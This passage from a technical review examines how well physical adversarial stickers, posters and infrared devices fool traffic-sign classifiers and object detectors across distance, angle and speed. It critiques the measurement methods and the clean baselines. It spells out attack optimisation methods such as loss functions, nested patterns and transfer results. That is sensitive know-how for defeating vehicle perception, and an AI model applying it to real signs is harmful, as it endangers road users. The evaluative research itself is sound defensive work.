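The art stickers show a milder form of the same trend. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%, so the attack barely succeeded. At 15 feet and beyond, "Speed Limit 45" received at least 67% and "Stop" at most 14%. Getting closer to the sign weakened the attack, as Lu and colleagues had predicted, but only at distances where a driver has almost reached the sign.

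GTSRB-CNN did not output the target label at three positions, all at an angle. It output "Keep Right" at 5 feet and 45 degrees, and "Stop" at 15 degrees from both 10 and 15 feet. All seven head-on views produced the target label, but a camera approaching a sign 3 m to the side does not view it head-on at these distances. It views the sign at about 14 degrees from 40 feet, where the researchers tested only 0 degrees, and at more than 25 degrees from 20 feet, where they stopped at 15 degrees. Most of the grid's angles are therefore smaller than those on a real approach.

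The paper's own braking figures raise a more serious doubt about the test distances. Eykholt and colleagues put the minimum stopping distance at about 5 feet from 10 mph (16 km/h) and about 45 feet from 30 mph (48 km/h). At 30 mph, a car at any position in the grid is therefore too close to stop in time. At 20 mph, the same deceleration gives a stopping distance of about 20 feet, so the car could still stop from the positions at 25, 30 and 40 feet. All four attacks succeeded at those positions, but that result comes from only three head-on photographs per attack.

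Distance also changed the classifier's input less than it would change a detector's. Both classifiers read images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers cropped and resized every photograph to that size. In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 30-inch sign is 125 pixels wide at 40 feet (12 m) and shrinks to 32 pixels only at about 48 m, so at every position in the grid the camera would record more detail than the classifiers could use. The results over 5 to 40 feet therefore show little about how well a pattern works at long range, where the camera records less detail.

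### Counting only where the clean sign is read correctly

Eykholt and colleagues calculate the attack success rate only over positions where the classifier labels the clean sign correctly. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label for the altered sign at those positions counts as a success.

Without this condition, the classifier's ordinary mistakes can be counted as successes for the attack. Suppose a classifier misreads a clean stop sign at 5 of 20 positions, all of them distant. If someone adds a sticker that has no effect, the classifier still misreads the sign at the same 5 positions. A simple count gives an untargeted success rate of 25% (5 of 20), while the conditional formula gives 0% (0 of 15).

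The condition did not affect the results of these experiments, because the system classified both the printed and the real clean signs correctly in every baseline photograph. It matters in any test that begins far enough away for the system to miss ordinary signs.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) confirmed that none of their classifiers gave a clean stop sign the attacker's target label. This rules out one kind of ordinary mistake, but it is weaker than checking that the classifiers labelled the clean sign correctly, because a classifier could pass while labelling it as some third sign.

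The conditional formula also has a weakness, because it leaves out the positions where the system fails without any attack. If a system reads the clean sign at only 2 of 20 positions and the attack works at both, the attack success rate is 100%, based on two observations. If the system never reads the clean sign, the rate is undefined. Papers therefore need to report the clean baseline and the number of positions used to calculate the rate alongside the rate itself.

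### The drive

For the second stage, Eykholt and colleagues mounted a smartphone on a car and started recording about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign. They drove towards it on a straight track in a mostly empty car park, at speeds between 0 and 20 mph (32 km/h), and stopped recording as they passed it. A member of the team held the sign. They made two recordings for each test, took every tenth frame, cropped each one to the sign and gave it to the classifier. Taking every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

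LISA-CNN classified the clean sign correctly in every sampled frame. It labelled the poster "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of frames and the sign with art stickers in 84.8%. GTSRB-CNN was tested with a different version of the art stickers and labelled that sign "Speed Limit 80", the attack's target for that classifier, in 87.5% of frames.

This is a much better test of distance than the grid. It starts well outside the braking distance at these speeds, where the sign is small in the image (about 20 pixels wide at 76 m for a focal length of 2,000 pixels), and it covers positions between those in the grid. Most importantly, its results contradict the prediction that an attack would work only over a short part of the approach.

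When the art stickers failed, the classifiers had read "Stop" from less than about 5 feet away. The researchers argued that these failures do not make the attack less serious, since a car that close to the sign cannot react in time. They added that they had not designed the pattern for such short distances.

However, the 15% failure rate for LISA-CNN is higher than expected. The last 5 feet are 2% of a 250-foot drive, so at a steady speed they would supply about 2% of the frames. The car probably slowed down or stopped beside the sign while the phone kept recording, which fits a speed range that starts at 0 mph. If so, the same stickers would have scored about 98% at a steady speed. The attack success rate per frame therefore depends partly on how the driver changes speed, even with the same pattern and classifier.

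A varying speed also makes the conditional formula for the drive harder to apply, because the formula pairs each frame of the altered sign with the same-numbered frame from the clean recording. If the car moves differently in the two recordings, the paired frames come from different distances. This didn't affect the result here, because the classifier read every clean frame correctly. If it had misread some of them, testers would have to pair frames by measured distance.

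The low speed limits what the drive shows about motion blur. At 20 mph, with an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a sign 3 m to the side, the blur at 10 m is about 5 pixels in the camera image. After the software shrinks the sign to 32 pixels, only about 1 pixel of blur remains. Large rectangles would probably still work with more blur, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not test bends, and they left a systematic study of lighting to future work.

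### Other classifiers

Both classifiers came from academic research, as did the models in most earlier attack studies, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues. Both were also unusually easy to attack. Pavlitska and colleagues trained the two designs, and a third that can straighten an image before classifying it, on both American and German signs. They then attacked each version with their own method, which optimises a pattern over random changes, as expectation over transformation does. One variant uses only shades of grey, so that the pattern resembles dirt or graffiti, and the other allows conspicuous colours. To imitate a drive, they pinned the printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them.

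| Classifier design | Training data | Inconspicuous pattern | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Design that straightens images | American | 0% | 0% |
| Design that straightens images | German | 0% | 100% |

LISA-CNN trained on American signs was the only combination of classifier design and training data that failed completely against both patterns. Eykholt and colleagues ran most of their tests on this combination. The same design trained on German signs almost entirely resisted the inconspicuous pattern. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that the small size of the American data set makes classifiers trained on it more vulnerable. In digital tests, they also found that five general-purpose image classifiers were mostly harder to fool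 than the three traffic sign designs.

These results do not contradict the 87.5% success rate that Eykholt and colleagues measured on GTSRB-CNN. The patterns and the mixture of signs in the training data were different, and they had refined their stickers by hand. But the differences between classifiers in the table are larger than most of the differences between distances in the stationary test. A success rate measured on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another, even over exactly the same approach to the sign.

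### Less exact crops

Eykholt and colleagues matched their hand-made crops to the photographs used to design the pattern, but a car's own crop may be off-centre or cut off an edge of the sign. They therefore repeated the test of the art stickers with partly random crops, ensuring only that most of the sign stayed in the picture.

| Classifier | Target label, careful crops | Target label, partly random crops | Any wrong label, partly random crops |
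|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 60% | 100% |

Poor cropping made it harder for the attacker to obtain a particular label, but the classifiers still seldom read the sign as "Stop". Some of those errors may have come from the cropping, since a badly cropped sign is harder to read even without stickers. Testers would need to test a sign without stickers, cropped equally badly, to separate the two causes.

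Even these crops always contained most of a sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in the full frame. This was the Illinois group's main objection to the experiment, and it was why Eykholt's group turned to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018).

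## The objection that detectors are different, and the attacks that answered it

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues at Illinois supported their objection by running pretrained versions of two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published photographs and drive-by videos of the altered stop signs. Faster R-CNN first uses one network to propose regions of the image that may contain an object, then another to label each region. YOLO predicts boxes and labels together in a single pass over the frame.

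Both detectors found the stop sign in every altered photograph. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt's group then supplied the videos at full resolution, and Faster R-CNN detected even small, distant signs in them. Lu and colleagues considered the effect too strong to need significance testing. They published sample frames and videos instead of counts, so there is no attack success rate to compare with later work.

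The result is convincing for these particular signs, but the experiment changed two things at once. Eykholt and colleagues had optimised their patterns for small classifiers whose workings they knew. YOLO is a detector, and it was also a model they had never targeted. Patterns optimised for one detector often fail on another, so the failure on YOLO does not show that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers.

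### The cropping argument

Lu and colleagues also explained why success against a classifier might not carry over to detectors. If the 32-pixel crops in the stickered-sign experiment fitted the sign closely, the sign filled its crop at any distance, and distance affected only how much detail it showed. Stretching each crop into a square also undid most of the foreshortening. The apparent robustness to distance and angle could therefore come largely from the cropping.

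A detector has to place its own box, and the placement is imprecise. The usual scoring rule accepts a box if its overlap with the object is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of the sign's width and still pass, because (1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/2. In a 32-pixel crop, that is about 11 pixels. Lu and colleagues suspected that such shifts would disrupt an adversarial pattern.

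Their two further reasons were that a detector takes in background around the sign, which a close crop removes, and that it works with more pixels. In the version of YOLO they described, each prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker may have to change more of them.

Finally, Lu and colleagues thought that robustness to viewpoint would be strange. For a pattern to work across a range of distances and two viewing angles, the network's errors must vary smoothly with all three. Training on many views of each object might produce such errors, but they preferred the simpler explanation that cropping had removed most of the variation.

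Eykholt and colleagues tested partly random crops, which weakened the attack but seldom restored the correct reading. This result is relevant to the claim about shifting boxes. The test did not involve searching a whole frame, though, so that part of the objection remained unanswered.

Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, and they expected that any such pattern would probably work only occasionally, from the right viewpoint. The cropping argument explains why the classifier results were weak evidence about detectors, but it does not predict what happens when an attacker optimises a pattern against the detector itself.

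### The Illinois group's own attack

In December 2017, three of the four Illinois researchers presented a stop sign that Faster R-CNN often missed and that sometimes fooled YOLO as well (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017).

They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. Twelve videos served to compute the pattern, five to decide when to stop optimising and five to test the result. In every frame they marked the sign's eight corners by hand, so that the program could paste in the pattern at the correct size and slant. The program then minimised

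(1/N) Σ maxᵦ φ(b)

where φ(b) is the stop sign score that Faster R-CNN gives to box b, the maximum runs over all the boxes in a frame, and the average covers all N frames. Like expectation over transformation, this optimises for many views at once.

A tiny change hid the sign in a single frame, but hiding it across the videos took large, obvious changes, even when the researchers added a penalty for departing from a normal stop sign. They also halved the resolution of the altered images and enlarged them again, which removes roughly as much detail as doubling the distance. Faster R-CNN had missed all 10 signs with single-frame patterns, but it found all 10 after this step. For one of the patterns computed over many frames, detections rose only from 1 in 110 to 8 in 110.

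For the road test, Lu and colleagues printed three patterns at full size (30 inches), stuck them on a real stop sign and filmed while driving past. They described two of the patterns as large and one as extremely large. A clean 20-inch stop sign was the comparison. The table sums their results for darker and brighter prints.

| Frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign | Far | Medium | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
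| Two large patterns, trees behind | 17 of 68 | 42 of 50 | 25 of 42 |
| Clean sign | 47 of 51 | 39 of 39 | 28 of 28 |
| Two large patterns, sky behind | 7 of 93 | 34 of 48 | 81 of 85 |
| Clean sign | 2 of 93 | 2 of 50 | 68 of 85 |
| Extreme pattern, trees behind | 0 of 34 | 5 of 25 | 8 of 18 |
| Clean sign | 28 of 34 | 25 of 25 | 18 of 18 |
| Extreme pattern, sky behind | 14 of 55 | 3 of 26 | 48 of 51 |
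| Clean sign | 20 of 51 | 15 of 26 | 45 of 51 |

The extreme pattern clearly worked in front of trees. At the far distance, Faster R-CNN missed the sign with the pattern in all 34 frames but found the clean sign in 28 of 34, although the clean sign was a third smaller. In front of the sky at close range, the same pattern had no visible effect. Lu and colleagues suspected that poor contrast with the trees had helped the attack succeed.

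The counts for the two large patterns are misleading without a clean baseline. Against the sky at the far distance, Faster R-CNN missed the altered signs in 86 of 93 frames, an apparent success rate of 92% for the attack, but it also missed the clean sign in 91 of 93. The comparison is imperfect because the clean sign was smaller, and a 20-inch sign looks as small as a 30-inch sign at one and a half times the distance.

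In front of trees, all three patterns worked best at the far distance, the opposite of the July paper's prediction. Lu and colleagues now found it hard to make a detector miss a nearby sign.

They also confined the changes to a small region, as a sticker would. Even extreme changes hid only distant signs, only some of the time, and only in digital images. They concluded that a detector's box-prediction step acts as a kind of natural defence.

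### Stickers and posters optimised for YOLO

Eykholt's group challenged that conclusion within weeks. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed photographs and a video in which two rectangular stickers hid a real stop sign from YOLO. A blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), added that the detector found the sign only from 3 to 4 feet away. The group published the method and the frame counts the following year in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*.

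The target, YOLO v2, divides the frame into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, for a total of 1,805. To hide the sign, the pattern must keep the stop sign score of every box below the detection threshold. The researchers made three changes to Robust Physical Perturbations, their algorithm for classifiers.

The new loss is the highest stop sign score among the 1,805 boxes. Once the optimisation has pushed one box's score below another's, it lowers whichever score is now highest. The July attack on YOLO had instead lowered all the outputs at once.

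In each round, the program also places the sign at a random position in the image and rotates it by a random amount. Early versions of the pattern failed as soon as the sign moved, because different grid cells then covered the sign. The rotation is only in the plane of the image, so it does not simulate a view from the side.

The third change replaced the penalty on the pattern's size with one on its roughness, called total variation:

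TV(δ) = Σ |δ(i+1, j) − δ(i, j)| + |δ(i, j+1) − δ(i, j)|

The sum adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is small for a plain bar and large for a fine checkerboard. The old penalty had produced pixelated patterns that became less effective as the camera moved away, while smooth patterns worked from farther away.

The researchers tested a full-size poster and a pair of stickers. Each recording began 30 feet (9 m) from the sign and ended when the sign had left the frame completely. They then gave the videos to Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the patterns.

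| Frames with no stop sign detected | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Both attacks succeeded against YOLO in a majority of frames, so a majority vote over each whole recording would have missed the sign. A vote using Faster R-CNN would have found it outdoors. Even these transfer rates overstate the attack's success, because Faster R-CNN needed a confidence of at least 80% to report a sign, while YOLO needed only 10%. A sign with a score of 70% would count as detected by YOLO but hidden from Faster R-CNN.

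The rates also count every missed frame as a success, with no baseline for how often the detectors miss an unaltered sign. That may matter little for YOLO, because a full-size stop sign at 30 feet is about 167 pixels wide for a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and an unaltered sign that large is usually easy to detect. The missing baseline could matter more for Faster R-CNN, which had a high threshold, or at the end of a recording, when the sign was partly out of view.

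The stickers did especially badly in those last frames, because YOLO detected the sign very often as they began to leave the picture. The poster did not have this weakness, probably because any visible part of the sign still carried some of the pattern. Detecting the sign that late would not help a car, so leaving these detections out would give a fairer and somewhat higher success rate for the stickers.

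The short range is a bigger limitation, because the whole recording falls within the group's own figure for stopping distance at 30 mph, about 45 feet. The researchers noticed that distance, poor light and sharp angles could remove the pattern's detail and leave only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. They suggested that an attack in those conditions might have to alter the sign's outline. They left tests from moving vehicles to future work.

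They also tried an appearing attack, with stickers meant to make YOLO report stop signs on a cupboard and an office wall. From within 10 feet, it worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary and noted that the attack was more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement.

### ShapeShifter

A third group attacked Faster R-CNN directly and tested from much farther away. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted expectation over transformation to a detector that may propose several overlapping regions for one sign. Each round of the optimisation has four steps:

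1. The program gives the altered sign a random size, rotation and position and pastes it onto a background photograph.
2. It runs the first stage of Faster R-CNN to obtain the proposed regions, and holds these fixed for the rest of the round.
3. It measures how strongly the second stage favours the attacker's label in every region, and averages the results.
4. It adjusts the pattern to raise that average, with a penalty for departing from a normal stop sign.

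Holding the regions fixed is an approximation. Faster R-CNN discards redundant regions by a rule that gradient-based optimisation cannot pass through.

Chen and colleagues criticised the Illinois sign as hard even for a person to see, because it stood out so little from its background. Their own patterns changed only the red part of the sign, not the white lettering. They made one pattern with the target "person", one with the target "sports ball" and one untargeted, each in a strong, conspicuous version and a weaker one.

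They photographed the printed signs indoors from the same 15 positions as Eykholt and colleagues, between 5 and 40 feet away. A targeted attack succeeded if the target label scored higher than any other. They counted detections with at least 30% confidence instead of the default 50%, which made the sign harder to hide.

| Share of the 15 positions | Strong: target label | Strong: missed or mislabelled | Weak: target label | Weak: missed or mislabelled |
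|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 87% | 93% | 13% | 13% |
| "Sports ball" | 40% | 93% | 27% | 53% |
| Untargeted | n/a | 73% | n/a | 53% |

The difference in results between the two "person" patterns supports the Illinois finding that fooling a detector takes large changes. The weak version worked at only 2 of the 15 positions. From 25, 30 and 40 feet, Faster R-CNN recognised it as a stop sign with at least 94% confidence.

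All six patterns failed at 60 degrees. Chen and colleagues attributed the failures to their simulation, which left out the distortion caused by an oblique view. The explanation is plausible, although two of the three strong patterns still worked at 45 degrees, where the sign already looks 29% narrower. The evidence at 60 degrees comes from a single position, 5 feet from the sign, with the camera turned to face it. At that position, the sign would normally be outside the frame of a forward-facing car camera.

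This kind of attack depends on how well the simulation matches the road. Members of the ShapeShifter team wrote in *Talk Proposal* (2019) that they often had to design, print and test repeatedly before a pattern worked.

In the drive-by test, a real stop sign and a strong altered one stood side by side in a car park. A vehicle approached them from about 200 feet (61 m) at 5 to 15 mph (8 to 24 km/h) while a phone on the windshield recorded 24 frames per second.

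| Pattern | Frames | Real sign found | Altered sign read as a stop sign | Read as another object | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | All | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | All | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | All | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is the strongest evidence from 2018 against the claim that changing distance defeats the attack. The drives started far outside the braking distance and covered a long, continuous range of distances. The real sign served as a baseline in the same frames, with nearly the same distance, light and blur, so there was no need to match frames from separate drives.

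The attack mostly hid the sign. The "person" pattern produced its target label at 87% of the indoor positions but in only 47% of the frames on the drive, and in most of the other frames the detector found nothing there. Indoors, Faster R-CNN recognised the untargeted pattern as a stop sign from 25 feet with 91% confidence, but it never did so on the drive. A few stationary photographs were therefore a poor guide to the drive, and in this case they made the attack look weaker than it was.

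The paper describes one drive for each pattern, so the 1,217 frames come from only three approaches, all on a track with no bends. At 24 frames per second, 405 frames last 17 seconds, and covering 200 feet in that time requires a speed of only about 8 mph. The results therefore provide little evidence about motion blur at normal speeds.

### Detectors the attacker has not seen

Chen and colleagues also tested the 15 indoor photographs of each strong pattern on seven other detection models. They counted an attack as failed if the model detected a stop sign, even if another label scored higher. The untargeted pattern failed almost completely. Six models detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh detected one in 12. The "person" pattern hid the sign in 45 of 105 cases across the seven models, but most of those cases came from three models.

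The attacks often failed even against other versions of Faster R-CNN. A detector's backbone is the network that turns pixels into features, which the rest of the model uses to predict boxes and labels. A version with a ResNet-50 backbone found a stop sign in 13 of the 15 "person" photographs and in all of the others.

Later work suggests that the backbone matters more than the type of detector. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) altered digital images to attack a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Its mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy out of 100, fell from 30.2 to 0.18. On the same images, RetinaNet, a different detector with the same backbone, fell from 28.7 to 2.2. A Faster R-CNN with a different kind of backbone fell only from 31.8 to 17.0.

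The same researchers printed a new stop sign using the ShapeShifter method and drove a test vehicle with a front camera toward it from 50 m away. The sign fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 m and 20 m, but a second model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel, detected it at both distances. The researchers did not report the vehicle's speed or a frame count, but the test shows that the method can work at distances from which a car at 30 mph could still stop.

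The early patterns transferred poorly between models, but the newer attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reached an average success rate of 95% in transfer tests on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on keeping its model secret to prevent attacks.

### What was settled by 2018

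The work on YOLO and Faster R-CNN answered the question that Lu and colleagues had left open in October, by showing that a physical pattern can fool a detector that searches the whole frame and places its own boxes. ShapeShifter also showed that such a pattern can keep working through almost all of a slow, straight approach. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving software by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), describes the July claim as an early belief that two papers from 2018 overturned.

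They also reproduced both attacks in a driving simulator. ShapeShifter succeeded at 12 of 15 positions, compared with 11 in the original test of the untargeted pattern. The stickers optimised for YOLO hid the sign in 66.4% of frames over the last 30 feet, compared with 63.5% outdoors. The original results are therefore unlikely to have been luck, although the simulator tests used the same types of detector.

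The Illinois group was right that the classifier experiments had not shown a threat to detectors, and that fooling a detector over many views requires a conspicuous pattern. In the long drives where attacks succeeded, the pattern covered most of the sign. By 2018, nobody had shown that two small stickers could hide a sign from a detector at the distances where drivers normally begin to brake.

The experiments also did not show whether hiding a sign would change what a car does. They measured detections in single frames, but a car's tracker can retain a sign detected in earlier frames. When Shen and colleagues tested the reproduced attacks on a simulated car with a tracker, the car still stopped in nearly all the scenarios.

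## Success measured band by band: distance, angle and speed

The first studies of attacks on detectors reported one success rate per recording or relied on a single photograph from each position. Zhao and colleagues (2018, revised 2019) measured success separately for each distance band and angle. They filmed a stop sign outdoors in four bands (5 to 10, 10 to 15, 15 to 20 and 20 to 25 m), at 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, on a sunny day and a cloudy day. Their attack success rate is the share of frames in which the attack fooled YOLO v3, the successor to the detector Eykholt's group attacked.

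The hiding attack covered 20 to 25% of a real stop sign with printed stickers. The optimisation lowered the detector's stop sign score and moved the values in its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the network, as far as possible from those a clean sign produces. It also pasted the sign into street photographs at plausible positions, because YOLO v3 was harder to fool when the sign stood outdoors on a pole. These backgrounds raised head-on success between 5 and 25 m from 31% to 53%, and the hidden-layer step raised it to 60%. The test location made a larger difference. One set of stickers worked in 92.4% of frames indoors but 53% outdoors, so an indoor test can greatly overstate an attack's success.

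### Nested patterns

For the appearing attack, Zhao and colleagues printed a 60 cm square poster. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the poster is 48 pixels wide at 25 m and 240 pixels wide at 5 m. YOLO v3 processes objects of such different sizes in separate parts of its network, one each for large, medium and small objects, and reports an object if any of the three detects one.

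Zhao and colleagues attacked the small-object part of the detector at every distance, because it relies on the fewest pixels and is the easiest to fool. The whole poster appears as a small object from far away, but only its centre is small enough from close up, so they nested one pattern inside another. If the centre were a third as wide as the poster, it would look as large at 8.3 m as the whole poster does at 25 m.

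To optimise both patterns together, the program repeats these steps:

1. It pastes the poster into a picture at some size s.
2. It finds the cell of the small-object grid (52 by 52 cells) that contains the poster's centre.
3. It works out the direction g in which each pixel should change to make that cell report a stop sign, with high confidence and low probabilities for everything else.
4. It updates the whole poster x if the poster is small in the picture, and only the centre if it is large:

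x ← x + ε · sign(g), if s ≤ s₀

x ← x + ε · M · sign(g), if s > s₀

Here ε is the step size, s₀ is the size at which the program switches from one pattern to the other, and M is a mask that equals one in the centre and zero elsewhere. If neither pattern worked near s₀, success would dip in the middle bands. Success stayed above 80% out to 25 m in head-on views under cloud.

### Opposite trends for hiding and appearing attacks

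The hiding attack worked better from farther away and from the side. It succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m and 70% at 10 to 15 m, averaged over the four angles. It succeeded in 83% of frames at 60 degrees and 60% head on, averaged over all distances.

The appearing attack showed the reverse. On the cloudy day, it worked in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 m from every angle, and in over 70% at 10 to 15 m from angles up to 45 degrees. On the sunny day, its success rate dropped quickly beyond 15 m, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to reflections from the poster.

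Both trends probably have the same cause. A detector reports a stop sign when the image contains strong enough evidence of one, and distance and oblique angles weaken that evidence. In a hiding attack, the evidence comes from the real sign, so the stickers have less of it to suppress at long range. An appearing attack gets all its evidence from the poster, so it becomes less effective as the camera records less of the poster's detail.

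The hiding trend could also have a duller cause, since a detector misses some distant signs without any attack. Zhao and colleagues checked this with a clean baseline for every cell of the map:

| Frames in which YOLO v3 missed the clean sign | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 30 degrees | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 45 degrees | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
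| 60 degrees | 0% | 2% | 7% | 28% |

In the farthest band, the detector missed the clean sign in 15% of frames on average. Correcting the average success rates for misses of the clean sign barely changes the trends with distance and angle, assuming YOLO v3 would also miss the stickered sign wherever it misses the clean one. The rate falls from 89% to 87% at 20 to 25 m and stays at 70% at 10 to 15 m. It falls from 83% to 81% at 60 degrees and from 60% to 59% head on.

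As a car on a straight road approaches a sign 3 m to the side, the viewing angle is no more than about 31 degrees between 25 and 5 m. The head-on and 30-degree results are therefore more relevant than those at wider angles. The head-on average was the lowest of the four angles.

Both kinds of attack succeed most at the distances where they are most useful to the attacker. Hiding attacks are strongest at long distances, while the car can still stop for the sign. Appearing attacks work best close up, where a false stop sign can do harm at 10 m because the car may brake at once. Testing hiding attacks only at short distances, or appearing attacks only at long ones, would therefore miss the attack at its strongest.

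### The best 100 frames

Zhao and colleagues also tested stickers in different styles, filming from 25 m to about 1 m at 30 frames per second with the camera facing the sign. They reported the success rate over all frames and the highest rate in any 100 consecutive frames recorded from more than 10 m away. They reasoned that 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, would show whether enough errors accumulate to cause a wrong decision.

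Measuring success over the best 100 consecutive frames has some merit, because a tracker responds to runs of missed detections and an overall average does not show how the misses are grouped. But choosing the window after the test overstates the attack's success, since a pattern that worked only during those 3.3 seconds would score 100%. Outdoors, stickers in red tones fooled YOLO v3 in 30% of all frames and 81% of the best 100.

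The 100-frame window also covers only a short stretch of road. The recording of the red stickers has 738 frames, so 100 frames cover a little over 3 m if the camera moved at a steady pace. A car at 30 km/h crosses that stretch in 0.4 seconds and records about 12 frames. At that speed, 100 frames would cover 28 m, which is more than the distance covered in the whole recording. A fairer measure would fix the stretches of road in advance, in metres, and report the success rate in each.

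### Newer attacks by distance

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 also give results by distance. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* presents DiffSign, an attack that uses an image generator to draw a poster resembling street art, for example with a ghost in place of the word "STOP". The poster is optimised so that a detector will detect it as a sign. The researchers printed the posters at 60 cm and filmed them at distances of up to 30 m, from several angles and in different light.

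The overall success rate of 83.3% combines very different results. The false speed limit sign worked in 97 to 99% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The results by distance band, measured head on in sunshine, also differ greatly between detectors:

| Distance | YOLO v5 (used to design the poster) | YOLO v4 | YOLO v11 | Faster R-CNN |
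|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 99% | 44% | 87% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 32% | 41% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 81% | 17% | 62% | 100% |

YOLO v4 shows the decline that Zhao and colleagues found for appearing attacks, but Faster R-CNN shows none. The trend therefore depends on the detector and the pattern as well as on the type of attack. The average success rate also depends on which distances are included. For YOLO v4, it is 64% over all six bands but 47% over the four bands beyond 10 m.

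The researchers suggest that YOLO v4 may be poor at detecting small objects. Filming a real stop sign of the same size in each band would settle this by showing the highest detection rate any poster could achieve. A test of an appearing attack also needs a harmless poster as a baseline, to show how often the detector reports a sign by mistake. The study gives neither rate by distance.

It does include a retest of Zhao's poster. On YOLO v3, the detector it was designed for, the poster worked only within about 15 m, which fits the sharp drop that Zhao and colleagues saw in sunshine. In a digital simulation, the poster fooled YOLO v3 in 98.6% of cases and seven other detectors in 0.5 to 20.4%. Success rates measured at different distances therefore apply only to the detector tested.

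*The Spectrum Strikes Back* reports a similar trend to the hiding attack's, but with a very different device. The researchers placed a small rotating display with infrared lights in front of a sign. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as a bright shape. The researchers filmed 30-second clips from 5, 10, 15 and 20 m with a stationary camera and counted every frame in which the model misread or missed the sign.

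The researchers chose the display's position using two classifiers and then tested the attack on ten other models, including two detectors. When the display showed a full circle in front of a stop sign, the average success rate across the ten models was 1% at 5 m, 51% at 10 m, 80% at 15 m and 81% at 20 m. With photographs taken only at 5 m, the attack would have seemed to hardly transfer to other models.

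For the clean baseline, the researchers left the display spinning with its lights off, to separate the effect of the light from the effect of the display blocking part of the sign. One classifier, trained on general photographs, misread the sign at 15 and 20 m even with the lights off, so the 100% success rates against it at those distances do not measure the attack's effect.

A classifier that reads a clean sign accurately and confidently can still fail under attack at the same distance. In another test, the researchers deliberately put the display in a poor position. With the lights off, a classifier trained on German signs read the stop sign correctly at every distance, with an average confidence of 99.93%. With the lights on, it misread the sign in 1% of frames at 5 m, 5% at 10 m, 86% at 15 m and 100% at 20 m.

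The four test distances are too widely spaced to show exactly where an attack starts to work. A different pattern on the same display never fooled Faster R-CNN at 5, 10 or 15 m, but fooled it in every frame at 20 m. The attack must start working somewhere between 15 and 20 m, and at some speeds, whether a car can still stop could depend on exactly where. Filming continuously across that range would locate the point.

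Two other studies show that attacks on a real object do not always improve with distance or angle. The edge patches in *The Outline of Deception* became less successful between 0.5 and 1.5 m, while the angle made little difference up to 15 degrees. Across all positions, the patches fooled the classifier they were designed for in 78.3% of cases. The researchers suggest that the small A4 prints lost image quality as the camera moved away. Lost resolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an A4 print at 1.5 m is still some 400 pixels wide for a phone camera with a focal length of about 3,000 pixels, and the classifiers read images of only 128 by 128 pixels. The cause of the decline is therefore unclear, so it would be risky to assume the same decline at road distances.

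The other exception concerns angle. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches that volunteers wore to hide from a detector. The patches worked best head on and less well at 30 degrees to either side, whereas Zhao's stickers did better from the side. The researchers ran 20 separate trials for each combination of distance and angle. These are better evidence than 20 neighbouring frames of one video, but 20 is still a small number. An attack that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials has a measured success rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%.

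### Results at different speeds

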